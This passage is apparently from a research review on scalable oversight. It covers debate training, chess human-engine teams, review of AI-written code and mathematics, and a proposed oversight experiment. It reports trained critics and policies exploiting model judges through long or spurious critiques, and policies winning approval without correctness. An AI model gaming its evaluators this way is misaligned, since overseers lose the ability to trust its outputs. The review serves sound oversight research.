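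Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. With the critic, the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 per cent without. A solver rewarded for right answers reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed

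(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45 per cent

of the gap. Two points is a modest gain, and the researchers consider the stability more important. A developer without ground truth can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't know when to stop training.

Some of the stability may have come from putting less pressure on the solver at each training step. The researchers used a quarter of the usual learning rate for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. This could have delayed the solver's exploitation of the judge, but it would not easily explain the higher peak by itself.

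The capability gap was also small. The judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the problems itself, and the policy went from slightly below that level to about 8 points above it. To imitate a wider gap, the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its answers to under 50 words. This weakened judge soon failed without a critic, but with a critic and a reply from the solver, accuracy nearly matched that of the ordinary judge with a critic alone. The weakened judge's verdicts still became less reliable during training, at about the same rate as the ordinary judge's but from a lower starting point.

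### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic is also being optimised, and it is rewarded for winning rather than for being right. The DeepMind researchers told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. In preliminary runs without a length limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge tended to favour. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think that players trained with debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless they face restrictions of this kind.

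In preliminary tests, critics that did not train alongside the solver worked no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. In ordinary AI assistance, a developer who builds a critic once and then trains a policy against it may therefore lose much of the critic's benefit.

In another test, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used the true answers to train the critic. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. But when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved slowly. The critic could detect errors, but the judge was too inconsistent or changed its verdicts too rarely. A better critic won't necessarily fix this kind of problem.

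Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026, also on mathematics, but with a weaker judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The critic may have had few real flaws to find, because the solver had nearly mastered the problems before training and the researchers limited how long the solver could reason.

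Spurious objections make a judge reject sound work. The solver can still improve, because a correct answer may still be its best chance of winning. But a developer couldn't rely on the judge to decide which finished work to use. An experiment that measured only the solver's accuracy would therefore not show that oversight had become less reliable.

Guan and Hou report in *When Debate Fails* a worse result for the prover-estimator protocol, in which an estimator gives probabilities instead of locating the flaw. They used the protocol to train language models on questions about long texts, where they could check the answers. The models consistently failed to learn truthful reasoning, and either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that conveyed no useful information. Training evidently did not find a good estimator here, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues had not shown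 that it would.

### Can people resist a persuasive policy?

Human judges may have similar weaknesses to the model judges. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

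The AI system's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length. Similarly, in the DeepMind result, a length limit stopped the critic from dominating the debate. Both findings suggest that restricting how much an AI system can write may protect an evaluator, though it would also restrict an honest assistant.

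Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion, not how well people check an AI system's work for errors, and their results don't show that false claims persuade people as well as true ones. But the results make it harder to assume that people will withstand pressure that model judges can't. They also leave open whether a persuasive critic would cancel out a persuasive policy or replace it as the main influence on the verdict.

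### The test nobody has reported

The clearest evidence of AI assistance failing under optimization pressure would come from training a policy on the verdicts of people with AI help. If their approval kept rising while correctness against ground truth fell, the policy would be learning to get wrong answers past both the people and their assistant. Rising approval with flat correctness would be an earlier warning. The experiments with model judges have produced both patterns, and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* found that approval from people working without AI help rose with almost no gain in correctness.

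No published experiment appears to have run this test with people assisted by a critic. The DeepMind study trained a policy against a judge with a critic, but the judge was a model. The contractors who worked with CriticGPT had a critic, but the policy they reviewed wasn't trained against their assisted verdicts. Kirchner and colleagues asked people to judge solutions from different stages of training, but those people had no critic and their verdicts did not affect the training.

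## What chess shows about people working with far stronger engines

The chess record covers a wide capability gap and the period in which it grew. None of the trials with people covered either. Players have used chess programs, called engines, as assistants since the 1990s, and in that time engines have gone from weaker than the best human players to far stronger.

### A gap measured for decades

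In 1985, the year he became world champion, Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and won every game. He beat IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost the rematch 3½–2½ in 1997. In 2003 he tied matches with two programs that ran on ordinary commercial machines. In 2006 the world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost the last major match between a human and a computer to a program on a desktop computer.

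Rating lists based on games between engines now put the strongest at around 3,600 Elo points, while no person's official rating has passed 2,882. The two scales are only loosely connected, but 800 points is a reasonable round figure for the gap between an engine and a top grandmaster. By the Elo formula, a player 800 points behind has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(800/400)) = 1/101

or about 1 per cent. A draw counts as half a point, so this means roughly two draws and 98 losses in 100 games.

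Oversight depends on whether a person with an engine's help can judge the moves of a stronger player. Retellings of the chess record often confuse this with whether a person makes an engine play better. An amateur who copies every move from an engine plays as well as the engine without judging any of the moves.

### Advanced Chess and the amateurs of 2005

Kasparov first tried assisted play in a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. Each player had a computer beside the board, a format Kasparov called Advanced Chess. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers, but this match ended 3–3. In a 2010 essay for the *New York Review of Books*, he wrote that the engines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are a small sample, but the result fits the idea that giving two players engine help narrows the gap between them.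 The score can't show whether either player did better than the engine would have alone.

Freestyle tournaments let teams use any combination of people, engines and databases. About 50 teams entered the qualifier for the 2005 PAL/CSS event, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, and games in the main tournament allowed 60 minutes a side plus 15 seconds a move. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that two machines running Hydra, a chess supercomputer, failed to reach the quarter-finals.

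Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the Freestyle Chess Tournament with American ratings of 1685 and about 1390. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they won the final 2½–1½ against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a colleague rated above 2600, who also used computers. Ignoring small differences between rating systems, Cramton playing alone without a computer could have expected about one draw in 100 games against a player rated 2600.

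The tournament does not fully support the standard lesson drawn from it. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process. But a single game decided the title, because the other three games in the final were draws. Nobody gave the same team two different processes, or gave the two teams the same openings and hardware.

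The story has also changed in retelling. Collins's *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* dates the tournament to 1995, two years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Strong results by people with computers would have been much less surprising then, because the best people could still beat the best machines.

The winners' methods are better documented. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), they describe choosing candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or the engines' suggestions. They then analysed different lines separately on three computers and compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder and Fritz. They also prepared heavily. Stephen had played hundreds of games between engines to test the opening they used to win the decisive game. An attacking move he had found in a correspondence game let the pair follow their preparation while Dobrov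 used up his time.

In that game the amateurs also overruled their engines on move 23. Almost every engine preferred a quiet pawn move, but the amateurs moved their queen because they thought it would force Black's queen to a worse square. They won, but the engines' choice might have won too, so the result doesn't show that the queen move was better. Still, the decision shows that they weren't simply copying the engines. They knew where their engines tended to go wrong, especially about consequences too many moves ahead for the engines to search.

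### Engines without people

Later tournaments fit the story of amateur success less well. ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reports that a team using Hydra won the second event. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that in a qualifying stage of the sixth, with 112 participants, a 32-processor computer called Mission Control finished first playing on its own.

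But the machine came only sixth in the final. Vasik Rajlich won, working with his wife Iweta, an international master (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). Rajlich had written one of the strongest engines of the period, so their win shows what experts could add rather than what an amateur could. In the 2017 Ultimate Challenge freestyle tournament, an engine finished first and the best team of a person and an engine came third.

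These results suggest that people's contribution shrank as engines improved, but they don't measure it, because the entrants, engines and hardware all changed between events. A proper test would enter the same engine on the same hardware twice, once with a person who can overrule it and once without, over enough games to detect a small difference. Vaccaro and colleagues had such comparisons from many other fields, and on average human-AI teams did worse than the AI system alone when it was better than people alone.

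### Correspondence chess and the disappearance of wins

Freestyle players had about an hour for each game, so they may have lacked the time to improve on their engines. Correspondence players have far more time. In the 32nd world championship final, they had 50 days for every ten moves and could use engines throughout. If people still add much to engines, the benefit should appear in correspondence games.

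The Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) lists the results of the first 32 finals. The *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* for the International Correspondence Chess Federation (Tani, 2025) gives the results of the 33rd.

| Final | Years | Games | Draws | Draw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 85 | 22 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 120 | 52 | 43.3% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 136 | 74 | 54.4% |
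| 21st | 2005–2008 | 105 | 72 | 68.6% |
| 26th | 2010–2015 | 136 | 112 | 82.4% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 127 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 119 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 136 | 126 | 92.6% |

The last two rows overstate how often anyone won by playing better. In the 32nd final, one competitor lost 13 games. The Chess.com post *32nd ICCF WC statistics* points out that 116 of the 120 games that didn't involve him were draws. In the 33rd, the only ten wins followed the sudden death of one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, and ten players shared the title.

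Engines don't explain the whole rise in draws, which were already becoming more common before the 1990s, while engines were still too weak to matter much at this level. The high draw rate may mean that people now add nothing to their engines, or that what they add no longer wins games, because a well-defended position is a draw even against slightly better play. When 97 per cent of games are drawn, a player who wins all the rest scores only 51.5 per cent, equivalent to a lead of about 10 Elo points. Easy evaluation tasks also make differences in ability hard to see.

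Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final with two wins and 14 draws, says people still contribute. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023), he credits his success to ideas that were "human inspired and directed" and then checked by computer, not to his powerful hardware. He thinks engines are still weak at long-term planning when the pawns are locked in place.

Edwards's own examples in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) suggest that this advantage has narrowed. In two earlier wins, he found moves that the engines of the time had missed. In the 2020 final, he tried a slow plan against Sergey Osipov to lure a black pawn forward. The first advance took 37 moves. He believed he could force the next one too, but only after more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which would have let Osipov claim a draw. He changed plans, and the game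 was drawn. He also says that one of his two wins in the final came from a clerical error. Edwards attributes the change to engines that use neural networks to evaluate positions, and describes slow manoeuvring as perhaps the main hope people have left.

### Judging a stronger player's moves

None of these tournaments measured how well people judge other people's moves, since players only had to choose their own. But an amateur with a modern engine can easily check a grandmaster's game. If the engine's assessment changes from roughly equal to losing after a move, the move was almost certainly a mistake, and the amateur can know this without understanding why. People with engines can judge players rated hundreds of rating points above them, as long as the engine is stronger than the player they are judging.

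A checker weaker than the player is less useful, as one of Edwards's earlier wins illustrates. On move 21 against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, the engines rated castling highest because it led to an ending with an extra pawn. That ending was a draw because Black could block White's progress. Edwards instead moved a rook, aiming for a different ending that was winning but too far ahead for the engines to detect. An evaluator who trusted those engines would have rated castling above the better rook move.

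In another win, against Evgeny Lobanov in 2017, his bishop move on turn 12 seemed at first to lose a piece, and engines confirmed that the move was sound only after searching deeper. More computing time would have been enough for an evaluator to judge that move correctly, but in the rook ending the evaluator needed an engine that could evaluate the position better. In oversight, the policy may be the most capable system available, and any trusted critic may be weaker.

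Even a strong assistant is little help if the evaluator can't tell whether it is honest. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a game designed around this problem. The design calls for a weak player, an opponent who would normally beat that player, and advisers who could beat them both. In the first game, the weak player had three human advisers, one honest and two assigned to deceive, and played against the engine Komodo 12. Somebody else assigned the roles at random, and the player did not know who was honest. The advisers could explain the moves they recommended.

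A player who chose an adviser at random would pick the honest one a third of the time, but a deceptive adviser could give good advice for 20 moves and recommend a bad move only when it matters. If the player can't follow the explanations well enough to notice the bad move, access to expert advice doesn't make the player's decisions reliable.

The result of a single game can't show how often a player accepts bad advice, because the player might win after accepting several bad moves or lose after following only honest advice. The player can also learn from how earlier suggestions turned out, which overseers often can't do. A better experiment would use many separate positions in which strong players agree on the best move but weak players can't find it, and count how often the weak players accept a bad one. Researchers could then keep the weak players the same and make the advisers stronger,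 to measure how that rate changes as the capability gap grows.

### Teaching the evaluator

In the cases so far, the evaluator's ability has stayed fixed, but strong systems might teach people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal representations for concepts behind its choice of moves, and kept those that another AI system could learn from examples and that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of games between people.

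Four top grandmasters first tried to solve positions based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and continuations for such positions, and finally attempted new ones. All four did better on the new positions than they had at the start. They received no explanations in words, so they had to work out the ideas from the moves.

An evaluator who learns this way may keep some of the benefit after the assistant is gone. But the experiment was very small, and its participants were among the people best able to learn from a strong engine. It also treated AlphaZero's choices as the right answers, so the grandmasters learned to agree with a stronger player more often. That is useful if the player is trustworthy, but it is not the same as learning to catch its mistakes. A gain on selected positions is also unlikely to close much of an 800-point gap.

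### How far the analogy holds

Chess makes oversight easier. Nobody trained Fritz or Shredder to win approval for bad moves, so their errors were not tailored to their users' weaknesses. The rules are fixed, and every game ends in a result that both players can verify. For positions with up to seven pieces, databases called tablebases give the exact outcome under perfect play. Players could therefore learn from experience which engines to trust and where each one failed, as Cramton and Stephen did. By contrast, someone evaluating legal advice or a research plan may wait years to find out whether it was sound.

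In other ways chess is a harder case. An engine typically offers a numerical assessment and a sequence of moves, while a language model can explain an objection and answer questions about it. Some good chess moves may have no short explanation because they depend on many specific variations. Evaluators might do better on tasks where the critic can give them something to check, such as an input that makes a program fail. Short thinking time also handicapped people in León and in the freestyle tournaments, but it can't explain the draws in correspondence chess.

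The chess record is therefore weak evidence that people will keep improving the work of systems far more capable than they are. It is better evidence that people can oversee a much stronger player when they have an honest checker at least as capable as that player. The person then adds little to the judgment, and the oversight is only as good as the checker and the person's reasons for trusting it.

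## Review of AI-written code and mathematics at work

Software companies and mathematicians already receive more AI output than they can check closely. Unlike most of the trials with people, their records cover real work by recent models, but nobody knows how many flaws the reviewers missed.

### A company that doubled its output

Programmers propose changes to shared code as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before they are merged into the main version. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull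 requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as AI-authored.

Total volume grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each reviewer. Automated reviewers took over much of the work.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review containing a written comment | 39% | 21% |
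| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People consistently approved about half of all pull requests without comment, so most of the decline was in reviews with comments. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but silently approved roughly twice as many pull requests as before.

The company's quality measures barely changed. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) fell slightly. Good review could produce this result, because automated reviewers may catch the bugs that people used to catch. People also reviewed the AI-authored changes seriously. These changes drew about 9 per cent more human comments than similar-sized pull requests by the same author in the same month, and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first human review.

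Unnoticed errors could produce the same result, because engineers revert a flawed change only if they notice the flaw. Suppose 1,000 changes merge, 40 of them are flawed, and engineers later notice and revert half of the flawed ones. The revert rate is 2 per cent. If review gets worse and 100 of the 1,000 changes are flawed, but engineers notice and revert only a fifth of those, the revert rate is still 2 per cent, even though the number of unnoticed flaws has risen from 20 to 80. Engineers may well miss more flaws when fewer of them have read the code.

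Developers may repair a flaw with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but they couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old defects or for new ones in AI-written code. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. This is mildly reassuring, but the share of AI-authored changes rose fastest after November 2025, so defects that take a year to surface would not have appeared by April 2026. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, and acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

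Human review is also thinning in open-source projects, with some exceptions. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, though maintainers may have read some without recording it. AI agents wrote 72 per cent of the review comments. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those from humans, even though agents' requests merged faster.

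Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, measured human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code across 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the rate fell by 64 per cent for changes with traces of AI use and by 54 per cent for other changes, which probably include some undetected AI-written code. Reviewers may also have less to say once an automated reviewer has commented, so the decline suggests but doesn't prove that they are paying less attention.

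### OpenAI's deployed critic

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that is part of Codex, OpenAI's coding system. It examines every pull request inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. The reviewer builds on the work on CriticGPT, but can also search the whole codebase and run code.

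Developers ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues therefore accepted somewhat lower recall (the share of real bugs it reports) in return for higher precision (the share of its comments that are correct). They want comments that make this quantity as large as possible:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a certain bug saves 60 minutes, checking the comment takes 15, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment that is 60 per cent likely to be correct saves an average of 36 − 15 − 8 = 13 minutes. At 30 per cent, the average is 18 − 15 − 14 = −11 minutes, so the reviewer should say nothing, even though three in ten such comments would identify real bugs. If catching the bug would save ten hours, a comment that is 30 per cent likely to be correct saves an average of 151 minutes, and the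 reviewer should make it. Developers can change how readily the reviewer comments by giving it their own instructions.

This rule makes sense for an optional tool, but it is risky if people take silence as approval. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz says people at OpenAI have started to rely on the reviewer this way. The company monitors how many issues still get through and considers the problem small so far.

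When the reviewer comments, authors change their code 52.7 per cent of the time. This is an imperfect measure of precision, because an author can reject a correct comment. Trębacz sometimes thought a comment was wrong and found out only after an hour's work that it was right. Experienced engineers hired to evaluate the comments also struggled to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. The rate is an even weaker measure of recall, because a reviewer that reported only the most obvious bug in every ten could persuade authors nearly every time.

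The comparison between human-written and AI-written code is more relevant to whether AI-assisted oversight keeps up. Developers acted on 53 per cent of comments on human-written pull requests and 46 per cent of comments on those Codex wrote entirely. Trębacz and colleagues consider these rates similar and see no sign that oversight is weakening meaningfully. But the lower rate may be because the reviewer is less accurate on Codex's code, or because developers are less able to act on comments about code they didn't write. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, and Lu and colleagues found that models accept more wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family.

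OpenAI's evidence also supports the premise that checking code takes less computation than writing it. In a test on known issues, the reviewer caught a large share of the serious ones while using a small fraction of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) spent on writing the code. Extra computation mostly reduced false alarms. However, the reviewer caught fewer known issues in Codex's code than in human code, and its performance fell faster on Codex's code as its budget shrank. Checking therefore had less of an advantage over writing on the kind of code that oversight increasingly has to cover. The test also included only issues that an earlier reviewer had raised and people had confirmed, so it doesn't measure how many bugs both had missed.

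### High confidence and missed defects

Experimenters can count the flaws reviewers miss if they plant them in the code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. In two of the six tasks, the code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. Participants were warned in the instructions that passing these tests did not guarantee correct code. They could read the code, run their own examples or ask the agent about it.

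People fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39 per cent. Success ranged from 8 to 75 per cent across tasks, but confidence hardly varied. In 34 of the 43 cases where people handed over defective code, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher when they had fixed the defect. An overseer could not have used these ratings to decide which approvals to recheck.

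In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the code beyond running the required tests. But in 23 cases their checks were only general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants obtained this kind of revealing evidence in 35 cases, but in five of those they did not recognise what it meant.

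Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and beginners 17 per cent. The agent's tasks were the same for everyone, so these results roughly indicate what happens when the capability gap widens because the evaluator is less skilled. However, there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. The less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident.

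Reliable agents may also make people less careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task the agent had done correctly came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the effect is uncertain. If it is real, people reviewing an agent that rarely fails visibly would have fewer reminders to look closely.

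These tasks were much smaller than real projects, and participants had no separate critic to warn them. Interviews with professionals suggest that some of the same habits exist at work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers restricted what agents could do, planned tasks with them and reviewed the results, but rarely watched them work. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects. Others saved time during review by

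- assuming that the agent had followed a plan they had approved,
- treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct,
- skimming the code or the agent's summary for anything odd,
- trusting the agent when they didn't know the subject.

Because of the last habit, some developers check least where the agent's knowledge most exceeds their own. One released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another felt safer when two agents gave similar answers, although models can make the same mistakes. Seventeen interviews can't show how common these habits are or how many errors developers miss because of them. Coding agents have also improved since 2025.

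### Whether companies use oversight protocols

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test the people who approve AI-written work. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research or software and ask those responsible to explain it without AI help, as in a thesis defence. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to hold back every release that depended on it until someone could. When a share f of the work would fail such an audit, n random audits find at least one failure with probability

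1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work fails, 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5 per cent fails, the same chance takes 90 audits. The idea has not been tested in practice, and a team that understands its code can still miss a bug.

Bodkin and colleagues claim that no frontier AI company has been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production. OpenAI's account of its code reviewer, which appeared about ten months earlier, contradicts this if "scalable oversight" covers any AI critic that helps people evaluate AI output. Trębacz explicitly presents the reviewer as scalable oversight in practice.

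The claim is better supported if it refers to protocols such as debate or recursive reward modelling. Trębacz and colleagues describe no debate in front of a human judge. They rely on automated checks when training models to write code, and treat the deployed reviewer as a separate task. In the talk, Trębacz says that OpenAI could use deployment to collect training signals for recursive reward modelling, but doesn't say that OpenAI has trained a policy this way. OpenAI has documented a critic in daily use, but hasn't shown that people who use it approve fewer flawed changes than people who don't.

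### Checking 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant enough to publish. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results.

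The release includes proofs in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Press reports don't say how many manuscripts lack a Lean proof. International Business Times says "some" proofs have a formal version, while Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* says "many". OpenAI acknowledges that the proofs without a formal version may contain errors. It consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about the release, but the panel has not endorsed the results.

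Corrections began within a day. Mint reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Those 17 are 2.4 per cent of the 722 manuscripts, but the true share with errors could be much higher, because experts typically need months or years to check a major result. Even at one manuscript a week, a single expert would need nearly 14 years to check them all.

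Some of the manuscripts may be too obscure to check in the usual way. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The author also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, about one of the prominent results. It called the result "a serious hallucination" and recommended a full expert audit. A reader who can't follow the proof can't tell whether the model's criticism is correct.

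Lean avoids this difficulty because it can verify a proof that no person understands, however capable the system that wrote it. This fits Leike's argument that a simple program can check the work of a much stronger system. Checking can also be quick. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Mint reports that OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on the solution and 17 on formalising and verifying it.

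But people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. A theorem about all numbers with a certain property is trivially true if no number has that property, and Lean would accept the proof. Formal proofs also don't show whether a result is new. An earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, came with a Lean proof for every result. Over the following days, experts read the nearly 250-page paper and found that two of the most exciting results used existing ideas without properly citing them, according to *Scientific American*.

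### Why these records can't settle the question

These records mostly lack ground truth. To get it, a company would have to examine a sample of approved changes much more thoroughly than its reviewers did, and neither He and colleagues nor OpenAI reports such an examination. In mathematics, Lean provides some of the ground truth, but the manuscripts that most need checking have no formal proof.

There is also no comparison group of reviewers working without AI help. OpenAI's critic reviews every internal pull request, so people don't review comparable changes alone. At the company that doubled its output, automated review spread while AI took over writing the code and each reviewer's workload grew, so any effect of automated review on quality can't be separated from the effects of those other changes.

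Nobody controlled the capability gap either. He and colleagues tried to separate the effects of three new models on developers' output. As a check, they added an invented release in August 2025, when no new model came out, and it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. They concluded that they couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of the general growth in AI use. Review quality is harder to measure than the number of pull requests, so the same records could hardly show how it changes as the models writing the code get stronger.

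Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. A reviewer with twice as many changes to read may approve more flawed ones even if the policy is no more capable than before. A rise in false acceptance at work could therefore come from a shortage of time, in which case adding reviewers might reverse it. Adding reviewers would help much less if the flaws had become too hard for people to recognise even with a critic's help.

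## Experiments that could decide the question

An experiment could provide the evidence that the workplace records lack, and researchers have already tried most of the parts it needs in separate studies. The design here uses code review as an example, but it would also work for medical advice or mathematical arguments.

### Policies, evaluators and help

Three generations of a policy write programs for the same tasks. Two groups of evaluators, novices and specialists, review the programs. Within each group, some work alone and others have a critic.

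To measure the capability gap, the experimenter first has the policies and the evaluators solve a separate set of tasks unaided. Elasky and colleagues used solve rates in the same way to describe their pairs of models. With the invented solve rates below, the gaps in percentage points would be:

| | First policy (solves 50%) | Second policy (solves 70%) | Third policy (solves 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
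| Novices (solve 20%) | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Specialists (solve 40%) | 10 | 30 | 50 |

The experiment uses both novices and specialists so that gaps of 30 and 50 points each occur twice. With novices alone, the experimenter couldn't separate the effect of a wider gap from the effects of other changes between generations, such as a more polished style. If reliability depends on the gap, specialists reviewing the third policy should be about as reliable as novices reviewing the second. If they do much worse, the third policy's flaws are hard to catch for some reason that the solve rates don't reflect.

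The experimenter randomly assigns people to work with or without AI help and keeps them in the same group throughout, because someone who has used a critic may learn what to look for and keep looking for it without the critic. The Google DeepMind paper *Human-AI Complementarity* took this precaution by splitting its raters into ten separate groups, one for each condition, with an average of 72 participants per group.

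Practice is another confound, since the same pool's unaided accuracy rose by more than seven percentage points between the first and last rounds. If evaluators reviewed the first policy's programs in spring and the third's in autumn, their improvement with practice could hide a stall in oversight. Each evaluator should therefore see programs from all three policies in random order, without knowing which policy wrote them, and should see each task only once.

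### Which critic to use

One assisted group gets a critic from the same generation as the policy, because a developer would normally build the critic from its newest model. The policy and the critic improve together in this group, so a second assisted group uses the first-generation critic throughout to separate their effects. Any rise in false acceptance in the second group comes from the policy, and the difference between the two groups shows how much the newer critics help.

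Critics from the policy's own generation may add less than their ability suggests. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how far models' mistakes overlap, after adjusting for chance agreement, and found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Such a critic may therefore miss the same flaws as the policy.

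The older critic differs from the newer one in both ability and similarity to the policy, so we can't separate these causes by comparing the two groups. A smaller third group could review only the newest policy's work, using an equally capable critic from another developer. If that group catches more flaws, shared blind spots are the likely reason.

The experimenter should also record how well each critic on its own tells sound programs from flawed ones, and whether evaluators check its claims, for instance by running the test it suggests. Elasky and colleagues propose a similar audit before anyone deploys a critic, but with their five pairs of models they couldn't separate the effect of a weak critic from the effect of a judge not checking its claims. In this experiment, novices and specialists would receive the same critiques, and the specialists might check claims that the novices accept.

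### A trained policy and a faulty critic

None of the policies so far has learned from these evaluators. The experimenter now makes two copies of the second policy to add optimisation pressure without adding ability. One copy trains on the verdicts of evaluators with a critic, and the other trains for equally long on whether its programs are correct. New evaluators with the same critic then review programs from both copies and from the original.

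If false acceptance rises only for the copy trained on verdicts, the policy has learned to exploit the evaluators or their critic. If it rises equally for both copies, training of any kind may have left flaws that are harder to detect. The experimenters need to retest both copies' solve rates, in case one became more capable. They also need new evaluators, because the policy may have learned the habits of the people who trained it.

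In another group, the experimenter alters a fifth of the critiques. An altered critique might call a faulty date check correct, or report a nonexistent bug in a sound program. Evaluators know that the critic can be wrong, but not which critiques are wrong. Suppose they approve 15 per cent of flawed programs with an unaltered critique, 50 per cent with no critique and 70 per cent with a falsely reassuring one. The 15 per cent rate would then depend on the critic's reliability, and falsely reassuring critiques would leave evaluators worse off than having no critique.

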